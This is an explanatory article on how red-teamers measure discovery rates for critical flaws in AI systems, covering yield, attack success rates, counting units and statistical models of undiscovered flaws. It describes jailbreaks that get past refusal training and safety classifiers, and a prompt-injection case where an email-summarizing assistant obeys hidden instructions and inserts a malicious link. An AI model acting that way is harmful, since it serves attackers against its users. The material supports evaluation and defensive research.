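# Discovery Rates in AI Vulnerability Testing: Measuring the Share of Critical Flaws Found When the Total Is Unknown

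## Vulnerabilities in AI systems and the figures called discovery rates

A discovery rate measures how fast or how completely testers find the ways an AI system can fail. Researchers and developers quote discovery rates when they compare safeguards, attack methods or teams of testers. The term has at least two meanings. It can refer to the share of a system's serious flaws that testers have found so far, or to the number of new flaws they find in a given amount of testing. Testers can count everything they need for the second, but the first depends on the total number of serious flaws, which nobody can observe.

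### What a vulnerability is

A vulnerability is a repeatable way to make an AI system do something its developer meant to prevent. Most of the systems discussed here run on large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text and generate new text. These systems have the ordinary flaws of software, plus some that come from how models handle language.

The best-known vulnerability in AI systems is the jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards so that the model gives help it should refuse. Those safeguards include training the model to decline and, often, classifiers, which are smaller models that monitor the conversation and block it when it becomes dangerous. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most or all forbidden requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons.

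In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads on someone else's behalf. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that summarizes a user's email. A scammer sends a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and puts a malicious link in the summary. The attack can succeed without a user error or a conventional software bug because language models often struggle to tell their operator's instructions from the data they are processing.

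A data leak gives an attacker information that should have stayed private, such as records from the model's training data or something another user typed. Definitions differ on which leaks count as vulnerabilities. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems does not count the extraction of a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026), a test of two AI agents that analyze business data, lists system prompt disclosure among its medium-severity failures. Two teams could therefore see the same behavior in the same product and report different numbers of vulnerabilities. Any count needs a stated scope, and the pool means all the critical vulnerabilities inside that scope, whether or not anyone has found them.

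### Who looks for them

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. The "red" comes from the Prussian army's war games of the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). The practice spread to Cold War simulations and computer security before AI developers adopted it. Majumdar and his coauthors note that the field still lacks agreement on the scope of AI red teaming and on how to assess it, which partly explains the confusion over its statistics.

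Large developers have their own red teams. Microsoft set one up in 2018, and by October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the volume of work made fully manual testing impractical, so the team built software to automate part of the testing.

Outsiders also test AI models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It puts the cost at less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. The company Gray Swan runs public red-teaming competitions and draws on them for the attacks in its benchmarks. Some developers also pay outsiders for findings through bug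 bounties. But according to Gleave in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak.

Automated testers work at a much larger scale. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a program made hundreds of thousands of jailbreak attempts against three Anthropic models, based on 7,826 harmful goals. Five other models then reviewed each apparent success, which counted only if at least four of them agreed.

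Different testers find different failures. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* used two programs to generate tests, one writing ordinary business questions and the other hostile prompts. Together they found 24 new failures, none of which was found by both. This was partly by design, since the programs targeted different inputs, but a team that ran only one would have had no sign of the failures the other found.

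### Why severity enters the count

A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to tell a rude joke and one that extracts weapons instructions are both vulnerabilities. A count that combines them is of little use, so testers usually count only critical vulnerabilities, those whose consequences pass a threshold.

The same technique can have different consequences. On Microsoft's scale, a prompt injection that lets an attacker steal another user's data is Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, but only Important if the victim has to click. Microsoft doesn't rate the severity of harmful content and decides only whether a report of it is in scope. A tester who wanted to count critical jailbreaks that produce weapons instructions would need a threshold from another source.

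In mid-2026, Anthropic wrote that no agreed framework existed for describing how severe a jailbreak is, and published a draft of one for cyber misuse. The draft rates jailbreaks from CJS-0 to CJS-4, as IT Brief New Zealand reported. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* lists its four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many distinct tasks it works for, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain the technique. The draft is modeled on CVSS, the scoring system that software security has used for nearly two decades. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also proposed a CVSS-style rating, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

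The choice of severity scale can change the count a good deal, because a flaw that is critical on one scale may not be on another. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reported 47 validated vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Only 21 of them reached the high-severity threshold of 7 out of 10. The score was a weighted average in which novelty made up a fifth, so an undocumented flaw scored higher than a familiar one with the same effects. In Anthropic's draft, by contrast, a technique scores higher if it is already widely known.

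If ease of obtaining a technique raises its severity, as under the draft's last criterion, a severity threshold will tend to select flaws that are easy to find. Testers will then look more thorough than they would on a scale that measured harm alone. Testers also need to fix the threshold before they start. Gleave describes developers who listen to outside findings but contest their severity, and if the threshold is still negotiable when the results come in, the number of flaws counted as critical will be too.

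### Share found, yield and attack success rate

Three figures are commonly used. Let K be the number of distinct critical vulnerabilities testers have found so far, and N the size of the pool.

- **Share found** is K divided by N. It measures how complete the search is.
- **Yield** is the number of new distinct critical vulnerabilities per unit of effort, where effort, written n, may be queries, sessions, hours or testers. It measures how productive the search is.
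- **Attack success rate** is the fraction of attack attempts that succeed, whether or not a success reveals anything new.

Suppose one team sends 1,000 queries to system A, another sends 1,000 to system B, and each finds 5 critical vulnerabilities. System A has 10 in total and system B has 100, but neither team knows this. The flaws found in A are easy to trigger again, unlike those found in B, so A's testers record many more successes.

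| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries sent (n) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Successful attacks | 200 | 20 |
| Distinct critical vulnerabilities found (K) | 5 | 5 |
| Critical vulnerabilities that exist (N) | 10 | 100 |
| Attack success rate | 20% | 2% |
| Yield per 1,000 queries | 5 | 5 |
| Share found | 50% | 5% |

The two systems have equal yields, but the share of critical flaws found in B is one-tenth as large. Ranking the systems by attack success rate would make B look ten times safer, even though it has ten times as many critical flaws and 95 of them are still undiscovered.

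When effort is measured in attempts, the yield equals the attack success rate multiplied by the fraction of successes that reveal something new. A high success rate can therefore go with a poor yield if most successes repeat earlier ones.

This happens in practice, at least in ordinary software. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) had AI models search for flaws in core components of Windows and counted both crashes and the distinct bugs behind them. Kimi produced 129 crashes and Grok 55, but Kimi found only 12 distinct bugs per 100 crashes, compared with Grok's 45. That works out at about 15 bugs for Kimi and 25 for Grok, so the model with more than twice as many successes found fewer flaws.

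Some evidence points the other way. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which searches automatically for language models' mistakes, found that models with higher error rates also tended to have more distinct clusters of failures, with a correlation of 0.864. So when one method tests many models, its success rate may be a fair guide to the variety of failures it finds. It is less clear that the rate is a good guide to the whole pool of flaws, because the clusters come only from failures the search had already produced, and a model that fails more often gives the search more failures to group.

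Yield depends on the search as much as on the system, and it usually falls as testing goes on. In the Windows study, each model received its budget in equal blocks of output tokens, the units of text a model writes. Over three successive blocks, Grok found 18, then 6, then 1 new bug, so a report that quoted only the first block would give a yield 18 times that of the last. Which model has the best yield also depends on the unit of effort. GPT-5.6 Sol found the most bugs for a fixed amount of output, 116 in total, but DeepSeek had the lowest cost per bug, at $11. Sol's first 51 bugs had cost about $1,500, or about $29 each.

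Earlier testing also affects discovery rates. In *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks*, one of the two test generators produced something new in 40% of its tests on one agent and in 5.9% on the other. The first agent had a systematic bug that nobody had noticed, while testers had already described the second agent's failures. The low yield on the second agent reflected that earlier work and does not show that the agent started with fewer flaws.

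### "Discovery rate" in published work

Published papers use the name for several of these quantities, and for at least one that is none of them.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested several versions of the classifiers that guard Anthropic's models. Participants looked for jailbreaks that would work across eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew adequate answers to more than five of the eight. An answer was adequate if it met at least half as many items on a grading rubric as the answer from a model without safeguards. The discovery rate was a yield, calculated by dividing the number of high-risk vulnerabilities by the number of queries that testers had submitted. It was between about 0.009 and 0.019 per thousand queries for the first three systems,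 and lower for the final one. The researchers chose this measure because the systems had received different amounts of testing, which is a sound reason to prefer a rate to a raw count. But yields tend to fall with effort, so a system that testers had worked on for longer could show a lower rate for that reason alone.

Wei and colleagues define their discovery rate as unique validated vulnerabilities per unit of time, which is a yield per hour instead of per query. But their headline result, a discovery rate 3.9 times that of human experts "under matched query budgets", is the 47 vulnerabilities their program found divided by the 12 the experts found, which doesn't account for time. A program that sends two prompts a second is unlikely to take as long as three experts typing by hand to send the same number of queries, so the ratio per hour could be very different.

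A third use of "discovery rate" is the share of applications in which a tool finds at least one vulnerability. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) describes a system of AI agents that looks for security holes in web applications, and reports "19 vulnerabilities across 6 applications (60% discovery rate)". The team tested ten applications, and the agents found vulnerabilities in six and none in the other four. The 60% could easily be misread as the share of vulnerabilities found, but it would be the same however many more flaws the six applications contained.

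Other papers measure the same things under other names. *Beyond Static Rules* (2026), on systems that turn plain-language questions into database queries, defines "Attempts per Discovery" as the number of attempts divided by the number of distinct, validated findings. This is the inverse of yield, so lower is better. To calculate its "Vulnerability Exposure Rate", the paper takes the questions the model normally answers correctly and reports the share on which the method made the model fail. This is a share of questions, not a share of flaws found. The researchers know both counts because they supplied the questions, and a single underlying weakness could account for many of the failures.

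Readers can usually tell what a discovery rate means from its denominator. If the denominator is queries, hours or dollars, the rate is a yield. If it is applications or test questions, the rate describes the test set. The rate gives the share of vulnerabilities found only if the denominator is the number that exist, and readers should then ask how that number was determined.

### Why attack success rates are a poor substitute

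Attack success rates are easy to compute and widely reported, but they are not a substitute for the other two figures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of the rates themselves do not support the conclusions drawn from them.

They start by treating an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, just as the survival rate among patients in a drug trial estimates the chance of survival in a wider population. In a jailbreak test, that probability depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests are of interest, what the attacker can do, and how the tester combines repeated tries into one verdict. They argue that comparing two rates is meaningful when two conditions hold. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Comparing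 two-year survival with a drug to three-year survival without it would fail this condition. The second, measurement validity, is that each observed rate validly measures its own underlying probability.

The first condition fails more often than one might expect. An earlier study compared two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the set-up and found that the method with the higher rate had 392 tries at each request, while the other had its final output judged once. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. The same researchers then put 160 requests, with no jailbreak, to another Llama 2 model and sampled 50 answers to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak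 methods in an earlier evaluation had scored 88% on that model, but that evaluation used a different judge, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable.

Measurement validity can fail at either end of the test. Some of the supposedly harmful requests are harmless. One widely cited set of 160 includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and of its ten requests about political activities the critics found only one whose fulfillment would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. At the other end is the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. If the true probability of success is α, the expected attack success rate is

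TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the fraction of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR the fraction of failures that it mistakes for successes. Take two systems with the same true probability, 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge catches 90% of successes on one system and wrongly flags 30% of failures, the expected rate is 60%. If the corresponding figures on the other system are 76% and 16%, it is 46%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that studies report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method, which they say studies rarely do.

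Some current work avoids the worst of this by stating clearly what its rate measures. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines its measure as the chance of a break within one attempt and applies it to 54 models. On its chemical weapons benchmark, that chance is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. A persistent attacker's chance of success is harder to infer from these figures. If every attempt had the same independent 1.4% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed at least once about 76% of the time, but real chances vary from request to request. In the critics' own experiments, settings with nearly the same single-try average gave very different results over 49 tries, because in some of them the chance of success was spread over more requests.

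Even a valid attack success rate would not give the yield or the share found, because repeated uses of a flaw count the same as the first and the calculation leaves out the pool. The critique still allows for red teaming that produces examples of failure, including kinds nobody had thought of, without measuring anything. Such examples are closer to what a count of distinct vulnerabilities records.

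### The number nobody observes

Testers observe K but not N. A team that has found 5 critical vulnerabilities can conclude from the count only that the pool held at least 5. The share found might be 100%, 50%, or well under 1%.

The difference affects how much it is worth to find and patch a single flaw, a question HackerOne raises in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*. Patching one flaw removes a sixth of the problem in a program that has 6, but the effect is too small to notice in a program that has 6,000. HackerOne runs bug bounties and has an interest in the answer, but its explanation of why people believe one number or the other is persuasive. It argues that for most of the history of software security, people assumed flaws were sparse because their tools found them slowly: "The discovery rate sets the perceived density." They were inferring N from the yield, which the two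 systems in the table above show is unreliable.

Finding no flaws does not show that none exist. Participants in a bounty program sent 569,000 queries to one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, and found no jailbreak that made it answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. Expert testers outside the program then found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Resilient Cyber describes a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof gives a reason to doubt that a system is ever free of flaws when the scope is broad, but it does not establish how many there are or how many would be critical.

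## What counts as one critical vulnerability

To count vulnerabilities, testers need a rule for deciding when two successful attacks exploit the same flaw. Until they choose one, neither the number found, K, nor the number that exist, N, has a definite value.

### Prompts, techniques and fixes

Suppose testers find 12 prompts that each get a chatbot to give dangerous help it should refuse. The prompts use four techniques. One change stops three of those techniques, and the fourth needs a separate change. The testers have found 12 vulnerabilities if they count prompts, 4 if they count techniques and 2 if they count fixes.

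N also depends on the unit being counted. Suppose 1,200 prompts would work on this chatbot, they use 16 techniques between them, and four fixes would stop them all. N is then 1,200 if we count prompts, 16 if we count techniques, and 4 if we count fixes.

| Unit | Found (K) | Exist (N) | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 12 | 1,200 | 1% |
| Technique | 4 | 16 | 25% |
| Fix | 2 | 4 | 50% |

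The same testing gives a share found of 1%, 25% or 50%, depending on what counts as one vulnerability. K and N must also use the same unit. Taking K from a log of prompts and N from a published list of techniques would give 12 out of 16, or 75%, which is meaningless because it divides prompts by techniques.

Prompts are the easiest unit to count, and a developer can rerun them after an update to check that they no longer work. But they are a poor guide to how complete the testing is, because changing a few words produces a new prompt. Techniques show what an attacker has to learn, so they are better for comparing teams or warning other developers, but people disagree about where one technique ends and the next begins. Fixes match the developer's workload, but testers can't count them until someone has tried to repair the system, and the count depends on the repair. A broader change that stopped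 all four techniques would reduce K from 2 to 1.

The CVE Program (2014) warned the organizations that assign its public identifiers for software flaws that "people count vulnerabilities differently." A draft from the CVE Program (2016) proposed basing the number of identifiers on which flaws could be fixed independently instead of on their type. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) use independent fixability as the test. If one error can occur only when another does, the two normally count as one vulnerability, and an organization that is unsure whether two flaws are independently fixable should assign a single identifier. It can also merge or split identifiers later, so a published count can change after testing has ended.

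Counting by fixes still requires someone to decide whether changes to several lines of code are one fix or two, as Spring (2023) points out in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*. This decision is harder when the system is a language model, because retraining can weaken many attack techniques at once without fully stopping any of them.

The software rules may also exclude many jailbreaks. The CVE Program normally doesn't treat getting past "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, unless the detection method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A safety classifier is arguably this kind of detection, so a jailbreak that a safety team rates as critical might not get a CVE identifier.

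Some AI developers define what counts as one vulnerability through the terms of a challenge. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for one universal jailbreak prompt that would get answers to all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions. A prompt that worked on only nine would not qualify, nor would two prompts that worked on five each.

### When a finding counts

Testers also have to decide which results are serious, repeatable and genuine enough to include. For universal jailbreaks, the severity threshold is often the number of questions on which the jailbreak must succeed. If a prompt had an independent 80% chance of succeeding on each of ten questions, it would succeed on all ten in a single pass only 11% of the time, but on at least eight of them 68% of the time. Successes on real questions are not independent, but the example shows how much a small change in the threshold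 can matter. The "high-risk" threshold in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is a choice of this kind.

Reproducibility needs a threshold because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same attack can work once and fail the next time. OpenAI's (2026) public bug bounty for safety problems requires an attack that hijacks a user's AI agent to work at least half the time. This rule keeps reviewers from investigating one-off results, but it also excludes attacks that could succeed with repeated tries, such as one that works 20% of the time.

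The number of trials also affects which flaws count. Suppose a reviewer tries each reported attack ten times and accepts those that work at least five times. An attack with a true success rate of 40% would pass about 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would fail about 17% of the time. Whether a flaw near the threshold counts toward K therefore depends partly on chance. More trials reduce the effect of chance but take more work.

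Verification determines how many false positives enter the count. Automated judges have particular trouble when real successes are rare. Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers, of which 10 are truly critical, and a judge catches 9 of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 109 answers, of which only about one in twelve will be critical. A judge that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time on the same answers, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of how many findings are genuine. Wei and colleagues reported 89% accuracy for their detector, but they also had experts audit a sample of results to estimate the rate of false positives.

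A false positive adds one to K even though it isn't a real flaw. If 40 vulnerabilities exist and testers report 20, of which 5 are false, the share found appears to be 50% but is actually 37.5%. An unrecognized duplicate also adds one to K. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a real flaw lowers K.

For attacks on agents, testers can often check what the agent did instead of judging what it wrote. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for prompt injections in AI agents. The program uses fixed rules to check whether the harmful action took place, for example whether the agent used the relevant tool and the expected side effect followed. A language model helps interpret unclear cases. The program confirms a vulnerability only if the rules are satisfied and the record of the agent's steps links the hidden instructions to the harm.

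This kind of check is harder for a jailbreak that produces dangerous advice, because someone has to judge whether the advice would help, and that judgment can depend on who makes it. OpenAI's own safety and security teams review the reports to its bounty program, and a developer has some reason to be strict about flaws in its own product. Outsiders who are paid per finding have some reason to be generous. Reviewers with no stake in the count would be preferable, at least for disputed findings.

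### Why the share of all flaws can overstate the share of critical ones

An estimate of the share of all flaws found may not hold for critical flaws, though testers sometimes assume it does. Suppose a system has 90 minor flaws and 10 critical ones, and testers find 54 of the minor flaws and 2 of the critical ones. They have found 56% of all flaws but only 20% of the critical ones.

The overall share is a weighted average:

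share of all flaws = w × (share of critical flaws) + (1 − w) × (share of other flaws),

where w is the fraction of flaws that are critical. Whenever testers find a smaller share of the critical flaws than of the others, the overall figure will be too optimistic about the critical ones. If critical flaws are rare, w is small and the overall figure hardly reflects them at all.

Critical flaws are likely to be harder to find than other flaws, because developers tend to put their strongest safeguards around the most dangerous requests and because a threshold such as ten answers out of ten rules out attacks that work only some of the time. But they can be easier to find if testers spend most of their effort on them or use a severity scale that gives extra points for ease of attack. Testers can avoid the resulting bias by counting and estimating critical flaws separately, but they will then have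 fewer findings for each estimate.

### Categories and diversity

AI testers often sort their findings into categories instead of tracing each one to a cause. He and colleagues label every successful attack with its consequence, the method of injection and the environment where the hostile text was hidden, such as a calendar or an inbox. Each distinct combination of the three counts as one vulnerability. On one benchmark, the full system found 96 combinations. A version that only explored new possibilities found 81, while a version that only followed up the possibilities it had identified at the start found 24. The version that found 24 nevertheless had a higher attack success rate than the one that found 81 (45.5% versus 40.0%).

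The 96 combinations may represent more or fewer than 96 separate problems to fix. A method that causes the same harm through email, calendars and shared files counts three times, even if one change would stop all three. Two unrelated weaknesses that share a combination count as one. The unit is still useful because it is explicit, and other testers could apply it to the same agent using the same list of categories.

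Diversity indices summarize how evenly the findings are spread over the categories. He and colleagues use two. If there are c categories and a fraction pⱼ of the findings falls in category j, the normalized Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ / ln c.

It equals 1 when the findings are spread evenly and 0 when they all fall in one category. The Gini–Simpson index,

D = 1 − Σ pⱼ²,

is the chance that two findings drawn at random, with replacement, belong to different categories. Entropy is more sensitive to rare categories, while the Gini–Simpson index depends mostly on the common ones.

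These figures can show when a search keeps finding the same kind of flaw. The entropy over consequences was 0.903 when the attacks came from Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.593 when they came from the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The entropy over injection methods was nearly the same for both models, but the smaller model's successful attacks led to a narrower range of harms.

Neither index measures how much of the pool testers have found, because N does not appear in either formula. Suppose one team finds six flaws, two in each of three categories, and another finds 60, split 40, 10 and 10. The first team scores 1 on entropy and 0.67 on the Gini–Simpson index. The second scores only 0.79 and 0.50, despite finding at least five times as many flaws in every category. If most of a system's flaws are of one kind, a thorough search should produce an uneven mix, so an even spread isn't always a good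 sign.

Category coverage, the share of categories with at least one finding, has a similar limitation. Wei and colleagues tested several versions of their program on the same model with six categories of vulnerability. One version found 31 vulnerabilities and another found 52, and both covered all six categories. If both counts follow the same rule, the model had at least 52 vulnerabilities, so the first version found at most 60% of them despite covering every category. A third version found 44 vulnerabilities in only two categories, which shows that a program can find many vulnerabilities and still miss most categories. Coverage is best used to find neglected categories, because it doesn't change with further discoveries in a category that already has one.

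### The argument that the pool is unlimited

If a system has infinitely many critical vulnerabilities, any finite number found, K, is zero percent of the total, so the share found is useless as a measure. Two recent arguments support the view that ordinary software comes close to this.

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026), in *Vulnerability Abundance*, offer a proof by construction. They wrote a program, the Vulnerability Factory, that starts with 11 deliberate flaws. Each time it runs, it writes a new software module containing five more, with details that depend on a counter. The proof has four steps:

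1. Every flaw the program generates belongs to a recognized class of software weakness.
2. Two flaws are distinct if they are in different components or have different parameters. Each new module is a separate component, so its flaws are new.
3. After k runs there are 11 + 5k flaws. This number passes any finite limit if k is large enough.
4. It is possible to list the flaws in order, so the set is countably infinite, the same size as the set of whole numbers.

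Because all the software in the world includes this program, the set of all software vulnerabilities must be infinite too.

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos respond to the objection that the flaws are deliberate by arguing that a proof of existence doesn't depend on where the flaws came from, and that the CVE system doesn't distinguish accidental flaws from deliberate ones. The second claim is wrong. The CVE Program forbids identifiers for flaws deliberately built in for education or research, and the Factory's source code describes it as a teaching tool. The ban was already in version 4.1.0 of the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules*, which applied when the proof appeared. This undermines the claim that every flaw in the set could receive an identifier. The proof is designed to hold without any finite number of the flaws, or even without four of its five templates, but the ban covers all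 of them.

The set is still infinite under the proof's own definition of a distinct flaw, so the proof depends mostly on its second step. Someone who counted templates instead of components would find 11 original flaws and 5 templates, or 16 in all, however often the program ran. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos anticipate this objection and answer that separate components normally get separate identifiers and need separate patches. That is a reasonable defense of their unit, but whether the set is infinite still depends on the unit. They also accept that it may be possible to find and patch every vulnerability in a particular, well-engineered program, which matters more than the theorem to someone testing a single system.

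The other argument, from Spring, concerns ordinary programs. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos cite it as joint work with Phyllis Illari. Spring treats a vulnerability as a set of states in which a program violates a security policy, and models programs as Turing machines, idealized computers with unlimited memory. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A procedure that identified all the vulnerable states of any program would have to determine which states the program has, and this would reveal whether it stops, so no such procedure can exist.

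Real computers have limited memory, but Spring contends that a model with unlimited memory is still appropriate for a program connected to a network or a human user, because the program can keep receiving new input indefinitely. Even an isolated program with 3.5 gigabytes of memory has about 10^8,400,000,000 possible states, and checking 10^77 possibilities is already far beyond any computer. Software verification can reduce the problem by proving facts about many states at once, but in Spring's optimistic example more than 10^1,000,000 combinations remain. He concludes that people should expect any modern system to contain more undiscovered vulnerabilities.

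The argument gives strong reasons to think that nobody can prove a list of vulnerabilities complete by a general method or by checking every state, but it does not show that the list is infinite. A program might have exactly three flaws even though no general method could rule out a fourth. The number of states is also a poor guide to the number of flaws, because Spring counts equivalent states as one vulnerability, and a single flaw could account for an enormous number of states.

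### Whether a finite pool makes sense for language models

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* takes the opposite view about the Firefox browser: "The defects are finite." Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla argues that people designed the browser in modules so that they could reason about it, and that an elite human researcher could have found any of the vulnerabilities the model found. It adds that this could change if AI-written code becomes too complex for people to understand.

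Mozilla gives no estimate of N, which could be very large even if it is finite. Its figures show how much the number of known flaws depends on the model used. An earlier scan by Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes. If most of the 271 flaws were already in the code at that time, the earlier scan found less than a tenth of what a stronger model found soon afterward.

This suggests counting only the flaws that a specified class of attacker has a realistic chance of finding, which makes the pool finite even if the number of flaws is unlimited. Suppose an attacker drawn at random from the class makes at most B attempts, and each attempt reveals at most one new flaw. Let qᵢ be the probability that this attacker finds flaw i. These probabilities sum to the expected number of flaws found, which is at most B, so at most B/ε flaws can have a probability of ε or more. With 10,000 attempts and a cutoff of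 1%, the pool holds at most a million flaws, and could hold far fewer.

The definition works for language models only with a suitable counting unit, and prompts are a bad choice because there are too many of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. Hardly any exact wording would have a 1% chance of occurring to a random attacker, so the pool could be almost empty even if most attackers succeeded, each with a different prompt.

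Counting techniques works better if testers have a rule for deciding whether each new success uses a known technique or a new one. A fixed grid of categories is even more definite. With 12 consequences, 8 methods and 5 environments, there are 480 combinations, and N is the number in which some attack within the scope would work. However, one success marks a combination as found even if it contains many other weaknesses, and the grid has no place for a method that nobody had thought of.

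Counting one vulnerability per fix works well for the software around a model, such as the permissions that control which tools an agent may use. It works less well for the model itself, because one change can affect many behaviors to different degrees.

The reply to the unlimited-pool argument therefore holds for language models only if the pool has a stated scope, unit and class of attacker. The class of attacker is the hardest to keep fixed. A published jailbreak or a better attacking model can let people find flaws they could not have found a month earlier, which raises N even if the system under test has not changed.

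## How the share found grows as testing continues

Once the scope, the unit and the class of attacker are fixed, there is a definite number of flaws to find. How fast testers find them depends on how hard each one is to find. Testers usually find the easy flaws early. Progress after that depends mostly on how many hard flaws there are, and early results contain little information about those.

### The expected share found

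Each flaw i has a detection probability pᵢ, the chance that one unit of effort reveals it. Let the unit be a session of testing, and assume that sessions are independent and that pᵢ stays constant. Then:

1. One session misses flaw i with probability 1 − pᵢ.
2. All n sessions miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.
3. At least one session finds it with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.
4. Adding these probabilities over the whole pool gives the expected number found. Dividing by N gives

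expected share found = 1 − (1/N) Σ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

The model comes from ecology, where biologists use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. A flaw corresponds to a species, and a test input to an animal caught in the survey.

If every flaw has the same detection probability p, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to 1 − e^(−pn) when p is small. The unfound share then shrinks exponentially. At p = 1/100, testers can expect to find half the pool in 69 sessions, 90% in about 229 and 99% in about 458. Each additional 229 sessions cuts the unfound share by 90%.

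For a given average p, the expected share found is lower when flaws vary in difficulty than when they are all equally hard to find. Suppose half the flaws in a pool have p = 1.99% and the other half have p = 0.01%, for an average of 1%. After 229 sessions, testers can expect to have found about 99% of the easy flaws and 2% of the hard ones, or 51% of the pool. If every flaw had p = 1%, they could expect to have found 90%.

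### When many flaws are very hard to find

The long tail has a simple mathematical form if enough flaws have detection probabilities close to zero. Suppose that near zero the density of these probabilities across the pool is about C·p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. A smaller b puts more flaws close to zero. Since (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np) for small p, the unfound share after many sessions is approximately

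∫ e^(−np) · C·p^(b−1) dp = C·Γ(b) / n^b,

where Γ(b) is a number that depends only on b. This is a power law. Halving the unfound share means multiplying the total effort by 2^(1/b), which is 2 when b = 1 and 4 when b = 1/2. If all flaws were equally hard, halving it would always take the same number of extra sessions, however many had gone before.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved that a tail of this shape produces a power law and that, under mild conditions, a power law can only come from such a tail. They studied repeated attempts at fixed tasks, including jailbreaks, where a harmful request takes the place of a flaw in the formula.

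The jailbreak data covered 159 requests and older versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama. On any single request, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over all requests followed a power law for most models, because a few very resistant requests accounted for most of the remaining failures. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which attackers broke on every request within the allowed number of attempts. It had no tail of resistant requests, so its success rate rose faster than a power law would.

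The result carries over to a pool of flaws, except that a finite pool always contains a hardest flaw, so a power law must eventually give way to exponential decline. This may take far more sessions than anyone will run. Testers also can't measure the tail directly, because after 1,000 attempts without a success they can barely distinguish a detection probability of one in 100,000 from zero.

Some discovery curves in AI red teaming record only the first success on each task, so they can reach 100% while many distinct flaws remain undiscovered. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents that assist with illicit tasks, plots how the chance that an attacker has broken a task rises with the number of strategies tried. It summarizes each curve by the area under it, which is larger for models that fail early. This helps compare two models that end up with the same attack success rate.

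### Yield, and two pools that look alike

The next session adds flaw i to the list only if all n earlier sessions missed it and this one finds it. The expected yield of that session is therefore

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

Every term shrinks as n grows, so the expected yield falls throughout testing. But it can fall to nearly the same level in pools with very different amounts left to find.

Pool A has 40 critical flaws. Ten have a detection probability of 1/100 per session, ten have 1/1,000 and twenty have 1/10,000. Pool B has the same flaws without the twenty at 1/10,000, so its N is 20.

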